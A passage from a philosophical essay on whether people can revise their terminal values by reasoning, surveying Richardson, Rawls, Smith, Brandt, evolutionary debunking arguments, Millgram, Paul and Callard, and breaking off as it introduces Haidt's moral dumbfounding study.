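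Richardson gives the fullest account of this kind of thinking in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one end specifies another if achieving the first would be a way of achieving the second, and the first adds something about what to do, when, how or for whom. For example, "visit my mother every Sunday" specifies "look after my mother". A son can't deduce the first from the second, since he could look after her in other ways. Visiting her is already a way of looking after her, rather than a means to doing so later.

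In the chapter *Specifying ends*, Richardson adds that the ends and norms people start with need not be strictly universal. Someone who believes in keeping promises may never have meant that people should keep every promise, and so can add an exception for emergencies without contradicting their earlier belief.

If many specifications are possible, choosing one could be arbitrary. To address this, Richardson argued in his Harvard dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986) that a person should choose the specification that makes all their ends fit together best. Since nobody can list all their ends in advance, he thought people rely partly on a trained ability to notice which ends a situation affects. For example, a son who notices that his mother is tired after his Sunday visits learns that the visits affect another of his ends.

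### The good parent

Richardson opens the book's introduction with couples who deliberate about whether to have children. A professional who worries about pollution may decide to have only one, and a poor woman disgusted by the world's cruelty may decide to have none. Those who do have children generally want to be good parents, an end about as vague as Aramis. Suppose a mother has this end and values it for its own sake. She might make it definite like this:

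1. She decides that a good parent makes sure her child succeeds at school.
2. She checks her daughter's homework every evening, and the marks improve.
3. When the daughter is fourteen, she hides a bad mark and lies about it. The mother realises that she also wants her daughter to be able to tell her things, and that the checking has made this harder.
4. She remembers that her own father was a good parent, though he never knew what marks she got. She is surer of this than of any theory about parents.
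5. She decides that a good parent helps a child learn to run her own life, and she stops checking the homework.

The mother did not discover that checking homework was a poor means to good marks, since it worked. She changed her mind about whether good marks were what she should be aiming at. The table shows how her judgments might change about three ways of bringing up a daughter:

| Does this count as good parenting? | At first | After step 1 | After step 5 |
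|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter gets good marks in subjects she chose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She gets good marks because her mother always supervises her | Unsure | Yes | No |
| Her mother lets her leave school at sixteen for a trade she loves | No | No | Yes |

The middle row is a case of interpretation, because the mother's original end left the question open and both specifications settled it. The bottom row looks like a revision, because she now accepts something she used to reject. She might say that her original "no" only meant "not usually", and she could be right, since ends need not hold in every case. But if the idea of her daughter leaving school would once have horrified her, she is probably remembering her earlier view as milder than it was.

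Someone who thinks terminal values are fixed could reply that the mother wanted to be a good parent all along, and that only her beliefs about what this involves have changed. School success and independence would then both be derived values, which she holds as parts or cases of good parenting. This description is right if she would stop caring about her daughter's independence once convinced that good parents don't encourage it.

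The reply keeps the value fixed by giving it very little content. A tyrannical parent and one who never says no may both want to be good parents, but it would be strange to say that they value the same thing. From day to day, a parent acts on some more definite idea of good parenting, and after a few years she is likely to care about that idea directly. If the mother would be sorry to see her daughter become dependent on other people, whatever anyone told her about parenting, then she values the daughter's independence at least partly for itself, and this is a terminal value she didn't have before.

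Reasoning contributed to this change but doesn't fully explain it. The lie made her think again, but her years of practice may be a better explanation than her reasoning for why she came to care. The example supports the modest claim that reasoning about how ends fit together can be part of how people acquire new ones.

### Scope, system and source

Richardson thought three obstacles had made reasoning about ends seem impossible. In his review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver sets out Richardson's answers.

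The scope obstacle is the idea that people deliberate *from* their ends and so can't deliberate *about* them. Richardson replies that deliberation can start from an end without finishing there. In one example, a person sets out to become a doctor, but the more they learn about medical training and practice, the better law school looks. A Humean would say that this person wanted something else all along, such as interesting work, and has found a better means to it. That may be true of many career changes, but it is a less natural explanation of another of Richardson's examples, in which someone who starts by wanting their country to be secure comes, through reflection, to choose courageous deeds for their own sake.

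The system obstacle arises because people have many ends, which often conflict. Without a common measure of their value, any choice between them may seem arbitrary. But if the ends share a measure, they seem to be only sources of a single quantity, which is then the only real end. Sidgwick thought rational choice needed a common measure, and Richardson argues against him at length.

Richardson objects to Sidgwick's attempt to rest ethics on a few very general axioms, partly because he thinks a judgment's authority doesn't depend on how general it is. He writes that "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest". The mother's certainty about her father is an example. In the chapter *Practical coherence*, he rejects the picture of a person's norms as a pyramid in which all support comes from the top. If any judgments can stand on their own, he thinks they are likely to be specific and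 scattered. A person can connect them so that each lends some support to the others.

Most people seem surer that it was wrong to drown a particular litter of kittens than they are of any principle about animals. But a firm judgment about one case doesn't show what made the act wrong, so it may not help much with the next case. Sidgwick wanted general principles partly because they would help with new cases.

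Richardson also has to show that coherence gives people enough guidance without a common measure. In *Reflective sovereignty* he holds that people can have a strong system of values and still revise any part of it. He thinks Dewey was right that people may revise any commitment, but wrong to conclude that there is little point in building a theory. He thinks a recent account of reasoning from cases leaves room for theory but protects too much from revision.

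Someone who accepts all this still faces the source obstacle. Perhaps people can revise most of their ends, but only in the light of an ultimate end that gives everything else its value. They would then have nothing by which to judge the ultimate end itself. In *Sources and limits*, Richardson describes this as a kind of foundationalism, according to which deliberation has authority only if it draws on an end that is beyond deliberation.

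Garver explains the answer with a comparison from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A good life might include some contemplation, some politics and a happy household. It is closer to the truth to say that such a life is good partly because it includes contemplation than to say that contemplation is good because it belongs to such a life. An ultimate end can therefore organise other ends without being the source of their value, and a person's confidence in those other ends can be a reason to change their idea of the ultimate one.

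Richardson's main evidence that people can reason this way is a pair of long invented stories about people who do, in the chapter *Ultimate ends*. He admits that his characters start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, which raises a suspicion of circularity. Stories can show that a way of reasoning is intelligible, but they are weaker evidence that people can reason that way, and weaker still that they often do.

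Richardson says that deliberation in which any end can be revised has no fixed stopping point, and that the person deliberating decides when to end it. Garver points out that this openness to revision may be unwelcome. Better reasons could later overturn an end that somebody adopted for good reasons, and some people may feel safer accepting their ends without reasons. He also thinks Richardson was wrong to treat the obstacles to deliberating about ends as mere inventions of philosophers. On Garver's account, Mill and Sidgwick had a practical motive for denying that such deliberation is possible, since people who can't reason about their ends can't be made to defend them in public.

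### Testing a principle against cases

Reasoning from coherence has a better-known form in moral philosophy, which *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025) traces to the years after the Second World War. Views like Ayer's implied that the Allies and the Nazis differed only in attitudes that no argument could settle, and many philosophers could not believe this. John Rawls, who had served in the war, offered an alternative in his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*.

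Rawls suggested starting with moral judgments we are reasonably confident in about particular cases. We look for a principle that would support them and test it on other cases. When the principle and a judgment conflict, we change whichever we are less sure of. We repeat this until the principles and judgments fit together and stay that way, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The equilibrium is "wide" if we have also considered other people's principles and their reasons for holding them.

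Suppose a woman believes that people should always decide for themselves what happens to their own bodies. She values this freedom for its own sake. Then she considers a man with a high fever who is so delirious that he takes the paramedics for burglars and orders them out of his house. She is confident that they should treat him. She can respond in three ways:

- She can amend the principle, so that it covers only people who understand what they are deciding.
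- She can give up her judgment about the case, and say that the paramedics should leave.
- She can deny that there is a conflict, because the man was refusing to be burgled and never refused treatment.

The last response doesn't work for a delirious man who recognises the paramedics but believes he is immortal. She is more confident that they should treat him too than she is in her principle, so she decides to amend the principle.

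She first proposes that people should decide for themselves whenever their decision is sensible. She tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who calmly refuses a blood transfusion, knowing he will die without it. She doesn't think his decision is sensible, but she is certain the doctors must not force the blood on him. So she settles on the other amendment, that people should decide for themselves when they understand what they are deciding.

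A nurse then proposes a rival principle: hospitals may treat patients against their will if the patients will be grateful later. The woman has to take this seriously, because it also explains why the paramedics should treat the delirious man. But the Witness might be grateful too, once he was out of danger, and she still thinks it would be wrong to force him, so she keeps her own principle. Someone less sure that forcing the Witness would be wrong might have adopted the nurse's.

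The woman has narrowed a value that she held for its own sake by comparing it with her judgments about cases. Nobody had to show her that freedom fails to produce something else she wants. At least for evaluative beliefs, this is a counterexample to the claim that argument can only work through means.

A Humean may say that her attachment to freedom has not changed, and that her wish to save a life outweighed it. Whether she feels regret is a partial test of this. If she still valued the delirious man's freedom to refuse, she should feel some regret about overriding him, as people do when they break a promise for a good reason. If she feels none, but would feel a great deal if doctors forced the transfusion on the Witness, it is more natural to say that she now values something narrower than before.

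Smith's main complaint about reflective equilibrium is that people who begin with different judgments may end up with different principles, and by Rawls's standard all of them would be justified. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that a person who began with monstrous convictions might make them perfectly coherent and so be justified in holding them. This is a serious problem for the method as a guide to what is right, but it is no reason to doubt that people change their values by using it.

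### Smith's unified desires

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith had argued that desires are subject to a similar rational demand. He accepted Hume's view that desires are neither true nor false, but thought we could rationally criticise even underived desires if they were not suitably general, or did not belong to a set that was as coherent and unified as possible.

Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains how Smith's view goes beyond Williams's account of deliberation. On Smith's view, a person also deliberates by asking whether an underived desire is for something desirable in itself. The person answers by trying to fit the desire into a more unified set of desires, much as a scientist looks for a law that would explain several separate observations.

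Unifying a person's desires can create one underived desire and remove another. Suppose a man hates to see dogs suffer and hates to see horses suffer, but has never connected the two, and he enjoys cockfights for their own sake. He asks himself what is desirable about sparing a dog pain, and decides that the same thing would be desirable for any animal. If he comes to want animals in general not to suffer, this new desire is underived, because he didn't adopt it as a means to anything. His concern for dogs may now derive from it. His desire to watch cockfights no longer fits with his other desires, and if he is rational he will tend to lose it.

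Smith held that a person is incoherent if she believes something is desirable but doesn't desire it. So when argument changes the man's belief about what is desirable, his desires should change too, so far as he is rational. Someone who keeps the belief and still goes to cockfights is open to criticism, but Smith's view doesn't guarantee that the criticism will work.

### Must desires cohere?

Hills, a philosophy student when he wrote his essay, doubts that being rational requires this. He first points out that conflicting desires aren't like contradictory beliefs. Someone with only five dollars may want to give it to each of two charities. Once he has given the money to one, nobody would think him more rational if he no longer wanted to give to the other.

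Hills then asks why a rational person should want a single general desire in place of several particular ones. Someone may like greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas for no underlying reason. He might conclude that he loves dogs, but reason doesn't require this, and he might then meet a Scottish terrier and dislike it. Hills compares him to Europeans who had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans were white.

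This is convincing for tastes, since nobody owes an explanation for liking poodles and not terriers. It is less convincing if the person thinks a poodle's pain is bad and a terrier's pain doesn't matter. We would expect him to name a difference between them, and if he couldn't, most people would think he had a reason to reconsider. The comparison with swans also proves less than Hills needs, because a generalisation can be reasonable even if it later turns out to be false.

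Smith's later position allows for this distinction. In a note in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that Parfit's criticisms show at best that *not all* underived desires are subject to demands for coherence and unity. If these demands apply mainly to desires that go with a belief about what is good, people can use coherence to argue about cruelty and fairness, but not about dogs or the sea.

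### Whether coherent people would agree

In 1994 Smith also claimed that everyone whose desires were beyond rational criticism would have the same underived desires. He needed this claim because he thought moral reasons apply to people whatever they happen to want. If fully rational people could want different things, what was desirable would depend on whose desires we started from.

This claim has many critics, including Terence Horgan, Mark Timmons, James Lenman and David Sobel. It is hard to see why coherence alone would make people's desires more alike. Suppose one woman cares most about her family and another about treating strangers fairly. If each makes her desires more coherent, the first may end up giving everything to her relatives and the second may refuse to favour hers at all, which would leave them further apart than before.

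Smith now agrees that his argument failed. He needed every *possible* rational being to agree, and neither coherence nor knowledge of means could ensure that. Agreement among all actual people would not have been enough, since it might be accidental. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, other possible people could still want something else just as coherently.

In 1994 he hoped that argument would make people's desires converge. As they reasoned better about what was desirable, their beliefs would converge, and their desires would follow. To show what is wrong with this hope, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer's and T. M. Scanlon's. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist,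 who believes, roughly, that right and wrong depend on principles people could not reasonably reject.

To deny that one of them is an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises are credible. He can't say that the credible premises are those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he defined that truth as whatever ideal reasoners agree on. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of "group-think or intellectual arrogance", but he now thinks he could not identify those faults without assuming the answer, and he calls the attempt "a failure".

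He still thinks that reason can criticise some underived desires for a lack of generality or unity, and that what is desirable is what people would desire if their desires were beyond criticism. But he no longer thinks that people would have to share *all* such desires. Different people may reasonably want very different lives, and he now thinks this makes it possible for people to choose how to live.

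### Smith's argument from agency

Smith's new argument starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts on its desires and on its beliefs about how to satisfy them. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite is one that is good at living off its host, whether or not it is a good thing that it does so. "Agent" is a kind like this.
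2. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that it would still do so if circumstances were different.
3. Of two equally simple theories about what reasons agents have, the better one is the one that makes ideal agents more robust.
4. On a Humean theory, an ideal agent has coherent desires, knows the means to satisfy them, and has self-control. But such an agent may want things now that will wreck what he wants later, and other agents may get in his way. His success depends on luck.
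5. Suppose instead that an ideal agent must also want everyone to be able to satisfy their desires and acquire knowledge, and must want not to interfere with anyone's doing so. Suppose too that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Each of them is then much safer, both from the others and from his own earlier self.
6. This second theory is as simple as the Humean one, since neither requires anything beyond the natural world. So it is the better of the two.

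If the argument works, every agent has a reason to help others and a reason not to interfere with them, whatever that agent wants. Anyone who lacks the desire to help or not to interfere can be criticized for lacking it. For example, Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays would be at fault because on Monday he is willing to impose agony on himself that he will desperately want to avoid on Tuesday.

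Step 3 is probably the weakest premise. An ideal agent plausibly does what he has reason to do, but it is much less clear that we should decide what his reasons are by asking which reasons would be safest for him to have. A Humean can say that even a perfect agent may fail if his aims are difficult or his neighbours are hostile. Similarly, we don't judge a theory of what makes a good chess player by how rarely good players would lose if the theory were true.

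Smith's own example of the parasite adds to the doubt. Parasites meet their standard at the expense of their hosts, so a standard that comes with a kind need not include any concern for others. Smith could reply that agents, unlike parasites, can interfere with other members of their own kind. But this shows only that each agent would benefit if the *others* wanted not to interfere. To conclude that each agent must want this too, Smith relies on the claim that an agent's being ideal depends partly on living among ideal agents, which a Humean has little reason to accept. Smith also admits that he has shown only that his theory is better than the Humean's, not that it is the best available, and he leaves the rest of the argument for later.

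Even if Smith is right, the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague, and his argument doesn't determine how much weight they have against people's other desires. He suggests that communities could make these reasons more definite by agreeing on social rules, or that philosophers could use reflective equilibrium, starting from these reasons instead of whatever they happen to feel sure of. Much of the reasoning about ends would therefore still consist of specifying them and making them coherent.

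Smith's argument is also about which desires are open to criticism, and a person may be unmoved by fair criticism. To show that self-control needs nothing mysterious, Smith imagines an agent who notices that he doesn't most want to do what he believes he has most reason to do. He pinches himself, and the pain makes him want to do it. A Humean could accept all of this, because the desire came from the pinch, even if the belief came from reasoning.

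## Revising a value through facts, origins and new experience

People sometimes lose a desire just by thinking hard about some facts, whereas Smith's agent had to pinch himself to bring his desires into line with his beliefs. They can also lose a desire when they learn how they came to have it, or gain one by trying something new. None of these changes requires anyone to make an end more definite or to make their values fit together.

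### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and seeing whether the desire survives. He called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy. He called a desire rational if it would survive the procedure or result from it, and he proposed defining "good" as what it is rational to desire. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that the relevant facts come from the science of the person's day, other publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic.

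Brandt wanted any change in a person's desires to come from the facts alone. According to Sennett in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each of these could bring in values from outside. So if a man gives up gambling because he admires his therapist, that doesn't show that his desire to gamble was irrational.

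The test applies to what Brandt called intrinsic desires. In an earlier paper he defined these as desires that would persist even if the person ignored the consequences of the thing desired and anything else about it that isn't part of its concept. The patient's pleasure in a good test result would not qualify, because she would have to ignore what the result indicates. Brandt's intrinsic desires are therefore close to terminal values.

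Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, describes four kinds of mistaken desire that Brandt thought facts could remove:

- **Desires based on false beliefs.** A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, but they care more about whether he is happy.
- **Desires that come from advertising or cultural bias, not from experience.** Someone dislikes the idea of a low-prestige job that would actually suit her.
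- **Desires based on untypical examples.** A person whom a dog once bit wants to avoid all dogs.
- **Desires that come from severe early deprivation.** Someone who grew up poor is driven to accumulate wealth.

The would-be stockbroker's desire looks derived, since he wants the job for his parents' sake. He would be a better example if he had come to want the job for itself and still lost interest when he learned what his parents really cared about.

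Brandt based his account of how desires disappear on the psychology of conditioning. A person can lose a learned liking if something unpleasant starts to accompany the thing they like, or if whatever made it pleasant stops accompanying it. They can also learn to discriminate, which matters most for Brandt's purposes. For example, someone who fears dogs can remind herself how the neighbour's old spaniel differs from the dog that bit her, until the fear fades.

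This explanation might imply that nearly every desire is irrational. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper quotes Brandt's worry that it might make a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother irrational. People learn to love these things by association too, and could remind themselves that a carol is different from the presents that used to come with it. The obvious remedy is to call irrational only the desires that reflection would extinguish, but then we often can't tell in advance which ones those are.

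Some desires that seem clearly irrational also pass the test. Brandt accepted that a desire can persist despite the facts because the person learned it so firmly in early childhood, and that it then counts as rational. Sennett objects that, by this standard, the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job are rational. He suggests a third category for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen, which would at least avoid calling the alcoholic's craving rational because it persists.

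### Argument or conditioning

*Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) argues that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would. An investor who wants shares only to make money should stop wanting them if she learns that the company is about to crash. But suppose a man who wants tripe for dinner would lose his appetite if he repeatedly pictured where tripe comes from. Hubin sees no reason why this should count against his eating it. Similarly, a woman's wish to spend her life with someone might not survive knowing every thought that person has ever had, but she will never have to know them.

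Piper makes the related complaint that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. The instruction to repeat the facts does sound more like training than argument. The investor, by contrast, does not need to be reminded repeatedly that the shares will crash.

But repetition can help someone appreciate a fact that bears on the choice. Piper gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. If he keeps thinking about that fear until he no longer wants to smoke, he has responded to something that counts against smoking. The man who loses his taste for tripe may have done the same mental exercise without finding any reason not to eat it. So cognitive psychotherapy can be either argument or conditioning. It is argument if the person gives up the desire because of facts they accept as counting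 against it.

A further difficulty, raised by Velleman, is that people can represent the same fact in different ways, which may affect their desires differently. A medical student who wants to be a surgeon might study a graph of survival rates or watch a film of an operation. The graph may strengthen her desire and the film may end it, although both are accurate. Telling her to represent the facts "vividly" favours the film, but it doesn't explain why the film is a better guide to what she should want. If she uses both, the result may depend on which she sees last. So there may be no single answer to what the facts would make her want.

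Velleman also pointed out that redefining "good" would change how people live. People use the word to decide what to pursue, so they need a reason to start pursuing whatever would survive Brandt's procedure. An alcoholic who learned that his craving had survived the procedure would be unlikely to take this as a reason to drink.

Peter Railton proposed a version that avoids some of these problems. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, a person's good consists in what he would "want himself to want, or to pursue" if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The fully informed version of the woman in Hubin's example might be unable to live with her partner but still want her ordinary self to stay. Velleman's worry still applies, because what the informed person wants may depend on how he represents the facts.

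### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument starts from facts about where a value came from. The best-known examples concern a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. But most object to pushing a heavy stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although that would also kill one person and save five. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like the switch did.

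The philosopher Peter Singer drew a moral conclusion from this in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Our ancestors lived in small groups in which people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting and pushing, and natural selection gave them strong feelings against doing so. Nobody had switches that could kill at a distance. Singer thought it could make no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was already possible a million years ago. With its steps written out, a debunking argument of this kind is:

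1. A person believes that pushing someone to their death is worse than killing them with a switch, because natural selection gave human beings an aversion to close-range violence.
2. Natural selection would have produced this aversion whether or not the belief was true.
3. If a belief comes from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true, the person isn't justified in holding it without some other support.
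4. The person has no other support for the belief.
5. So the person isn't justified in holding it.

None of these premises mentions a further end for which the person values pushing or not pushing, so the argument can target an underived value directly. It works like the news about the red lamp, which undermined a belief that rested on no premise. Underived beliefs may even be especially vulnerable to such arguments. Someone who believes that people should keep promises because trust is useful still has that reason after learning where the belief came from, whereas someone who simply finds a belief obvious may have no other support for it.

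The argument shows only that the belief lacks justification. The belief could still be true, just as the wall could be red under the red lamp. Many philosophers would also reject premise 4 in this case, because pushing the stranger uses his body to save the others, whereas the man on the track would die without being used. Whether or not this is a good reason, it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about shoving.

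Selim Berker argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans do not help support the conclusions of such arguments. The arguments persuade people only if they already agree that it doesn't matter morally whether a killing is up close, and they have to decide that by thinking about killing. This seems right about Singer's use of the scans, but facts about a value's origins can still prompt people to ask whether a distinction they have always drawn makes sense.

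### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street gave a much more general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), directed at realists who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, people think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and creatures who felt this way tended to leave more descendants. Street asked realists how this influence relates to the independent truth about value.

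If natural selection pushed people towards beliefs about value that have nothing to do with the truth, a few of those beliefs might be true by luck, but we should expect most to be wrong. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes.

If evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value, the realist presumably thinks that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise that truth. Street replied that biologists have a better explanation. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children survived. This explains the feeling without assuming that it was correct, much as an animal can benefit from flinching at a loud noise even if there is no truth about whether it ought to flinch.

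Street concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what people value. She did not conclude that people should stop valuing their children. A father can accept everything she says about natural selection, give up realism if he ever believed it, and still favour his daughter, so Street's argument is a poor model for talking him out of it.

### Two replies to debunking

One reply to debunkers is that their arguments undermine every value or none. Singer thinks we should save five people instead of one because he cares about suffering and death, but natural selection also explains why people hate pain and fear dying. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the aversion to pushing, it should also discredit Singer's concern for suffering and death, which would leave him no reason to save anyone.

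Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that some moral beliefs have no evolutionary explanation. They thought natural selection would not favour equal concern for strangers, so Sidgwick's axiom that each person's good matters equally must come from reason. But the axiom doesn't specify what is good. To apply it, people need a further belief, such as the belief that pain is bad, which evolution easily explains.

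A debunking argument can be narrower than this. Suppose a juror distrusts a witness and then realises that her accent reminds him of a teacher he hated. He has good reason to set aside his impression of her, but not his impressions of the other witnesses. He relies on his ordinary beliefs about what makes people honest, which the discovery gives him no reason to doubt. Similarly, the LessWrong author could suspect that freedom had felt fundamental because one political camp was fighting about it, without doubting every value that camp held. Narrow arguments like these target values whose origins a person already has reason to distrust, so they need not undermine all of that person's values.

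The other reply is that a bad origin matters only if values can be mistaken. Guy Kahane argued in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that debunking arguments in ethics presuppose objective moral facts. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors get enough energy. They don't stop enjoying chocolate when they learn this, because enjoying it never involved believing it was good independently of anyone's tastes.

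But a person can be mistaken about value without believing in facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes. On Lewis's dispositional account, for example, someone who values a thing only because of propaganda may well be mistaken, since she might not value it under ideal conditions. Kahane's point does apply to someone who claims only that she wants the thing. She can still dislike having been fooled, but that is another of her desires.

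The effect of a debunking argument on the desire itself is harder to predict. Piper doubts that someone who grew up poor would stop wanting wealth by reflecting on that fact, and suggests that he might even congratulate himself on how far he has come. That pride may be justified if the wealth is worth having. The origin of his drive gives him a reason to check whether wealth is worth having, and he may find that it is.

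### Learning what is worth pursuing

Many people discover that something is worth doing only by doing it. Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that this is a form of reasoning. On his view, people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn what is true. They notice that particular things are worthwhile and generalise from them, and pleasure and displeasure play a role similar to that of observation in science.

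Suppose an accountant joins a choir because his wife asks him to. He expects to be bored, but the first two rehearsals absorb him, and he concludes that choral singing is worth doing. When the choir spends a month on a piece that needs no skill, he finds it tedious and concludes instead that singing difficult music with other people is worth doing. He has generalised from experience and then corrected the generalisation, as a naturalist might with a claim about birds.

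Millgram thought people need this kind of reasoning because they keep meeting situations that their existing desires don't prepare them for. If they could reason only about how to get what they already wanted, they would often have nothing sensible to reason from. The accountant had never wanted to sing, so thinking about how to satisfy his desires would not have led him to a choir.

A Humean would say that he had always wanted to enjoy himself and has found a new way to do it, which would make singing a means to pleasure. But he might treat his enjoyment as a sign that singing is worth doing rather than as his goal. One test is whether he distrusts the enjoyment in some conditions. If he had spent an evening happily staring at a wall after taking a drug, he probably wouldn't conclude that walls are worth staring at. People discount pleasure in such cases the way they discount what they see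 in bad light, as we would expect from Millgram's comparison.

The comparison is weaker when people disagree. If two people look at a bird in good light and report different colours, at least one of them is wrong. But if the accountant loves choral singing and his brother tries it and hates it, the natural conclusion is that it suits only one of them. So when people try something, they may often be learning whether it is worth pursuing *for them*.

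### Experiences that change the judge

Some experiences change people so much that it is unclear what they have learned. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It can teach someone what something is like when they could not have learned this any other way, as a first taste of durian does. It can also change what a person cares about. Paul argues that having a first child often does both.

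L. A. Paul illustrates the problem by supposing that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires are delighted. As they tell you, you can't imagine what it is like until you try it, and you can't go back. Your friends may have discovered that the life is good, or they may simply have acquired a vampire's tastes.

A choice like this is awkward for decision theory. Suppose a woman's utilities for two kinds of life would change as follows if she had a child:

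| | Before having a child | After having a child |
|---|---|---|
| Life without a child | 8 | 2 |
| Life with a child | 3 | 9 |

Her present utilities favour staying childless, while those she would have as a parent favour having the child. Paul adds that she can't really know her present utility for life with a child, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) had asked a similar question about choosing between a secular and a religious life, namely how people could compare the loves and hates of the different persons they would become.

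Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. That is a coherent reason to have a child, but it doesn't settle whether the mother's new values are an improvement. Mill wanted to compare two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both, but if one of the experiences changes the judges' values, they may agree only because it changed them all in the same way.

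### Callard's music student

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who gradually and deliberately come to value something. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. For now she finds symphonies long and hard to follow, but she suspects there is something in them that she can't yet hear.

The student can't yet listen to a symphony for its musical value, because she doesn't grasp that value well enough for it to keep her listening. She may have to rely on things she already cares about, such as a good grade, the thought of being a cultured person, or some chocolate she might promise herself for staying awake to the end.

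Callard thinks these motives don't fully describe the student's reason for listening. Suppose the teacher offered her top marks without any listening, and a friend taught her enough phrases to pass for an expert at parties. A classmate who took the course only for the grade and the prestige would be delighted. The student who wants to appreciate music would feel she had missed the point of the class, although she couldn't yet say clearly what it was.

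Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", or anticipatory. The student acts on the value of music as far as she understands it, and admits that she understands it poorly. The grade and the chocolate stand in for a better reason that she hopes to have later. If she still listened only for the prestige after ten years, she would have failed by her own standard.

This is why Callard denies that the new value derives from an old one. She considers a dilemma about people who try to give themselves new values. If the student's love of music followed from something she already valued, she would only have worked out what she was already committed to, not acquired a new value. If it didn't follow, she seems to have had no reason to acquire it, and the change merely happened to her. Callard replies that the student's reasons depend on the value she is moving towards. Her efforts now make sense as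 an early, clumsy form of appreciating music, just as an apprentice's crooked joints make sense as attempts at good carpentry.

Schmidtz's medical student only wanted something to live for, so she could have recognised success without knowing anything about medicine in advance. The music student, by contrast, can't judge her success by the wishes she started with and has to learn the standard as she learns the music.

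The student already wanted to appreciate music, which surely explains why she enrolled. One can object that this old desire explains everything. But she wants to appreciate music because she thinks it is worth appreciating, not because appreciation would serve some further aim. If she comes to love a quartet, she will love the quartet rather than the satisfaction of having carried out her plan.

A more serious objection is that someone could aspire in the same way to a value that doesn't exist. A student of numerology may also sense that there is something he can't yet grasp, work hard at it, and end up loving it. His progress would feel much the same to him. Callard can reply that he never had good reasons, because numerology has nothing of the right kind to appreciate. But then we can't tell whether the music student had a reason until we know whether music is valuable, and we can't learn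 that from her effort or her later enthusiasm.

### What a Humean can accept

Humeans can accept that vivid facts remove desires, and Brandt agreed with them that belief alone never motivates anyone. But if the desire was underived, a strict Humean has to attribute its loss to conditioning or to another desire that the facts aroused, as with the man who had dreamed of living on an island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related limit on "laundering" desires, which means correcting them before asking how best to satisfy them. A Humean can set aside desires that would not survive accurate information and calm thought. But setting aside a desire that would survive, on the grounds that its object is bad, requires a standard from outside the person's own dispositions.

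A Humean can also accept that debunking arguments undermine evaluative beliefs. The juror's distrust may disappear when he learns where it came from, because he wants to be fair and his distrust consists largely of beliefs about the witness. If a desire fades after its holder learns its origin, the Humean will look for another desire to explain the change, such as a wish not to be duped, or will treat the fading as merely a causal effect of the news.

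Paul's account is easy for a Humean to accept, since no Humean denies that having a child can change what people want. A Humean can accept Millgram's account only if the accountant's enjoyment showed him how to get something he already wanted. Callard's is the hardest to accommodate. A Humean can say that the student wanted to appreciate music, put herself where this might happen, and was lucky. But on that description she never reasoned her way towards desiring the music itself, and Callard thinks she was doing that all along.

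## Experiments on whether moral judgments yield to argument

Philosophers' examples of people changing their minds are mostly imaginary, like Callard's music student. Psychologists have studied how real people respond to arguments about their moral judgments. But they seldom ask whether someone holds a judgment for the sake of something else, so a judgment that changes in an experiment may have been a derived one.

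### Julie and Mark

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a famous report that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, describes interviews with 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while travelling in France on a college vacation. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer.

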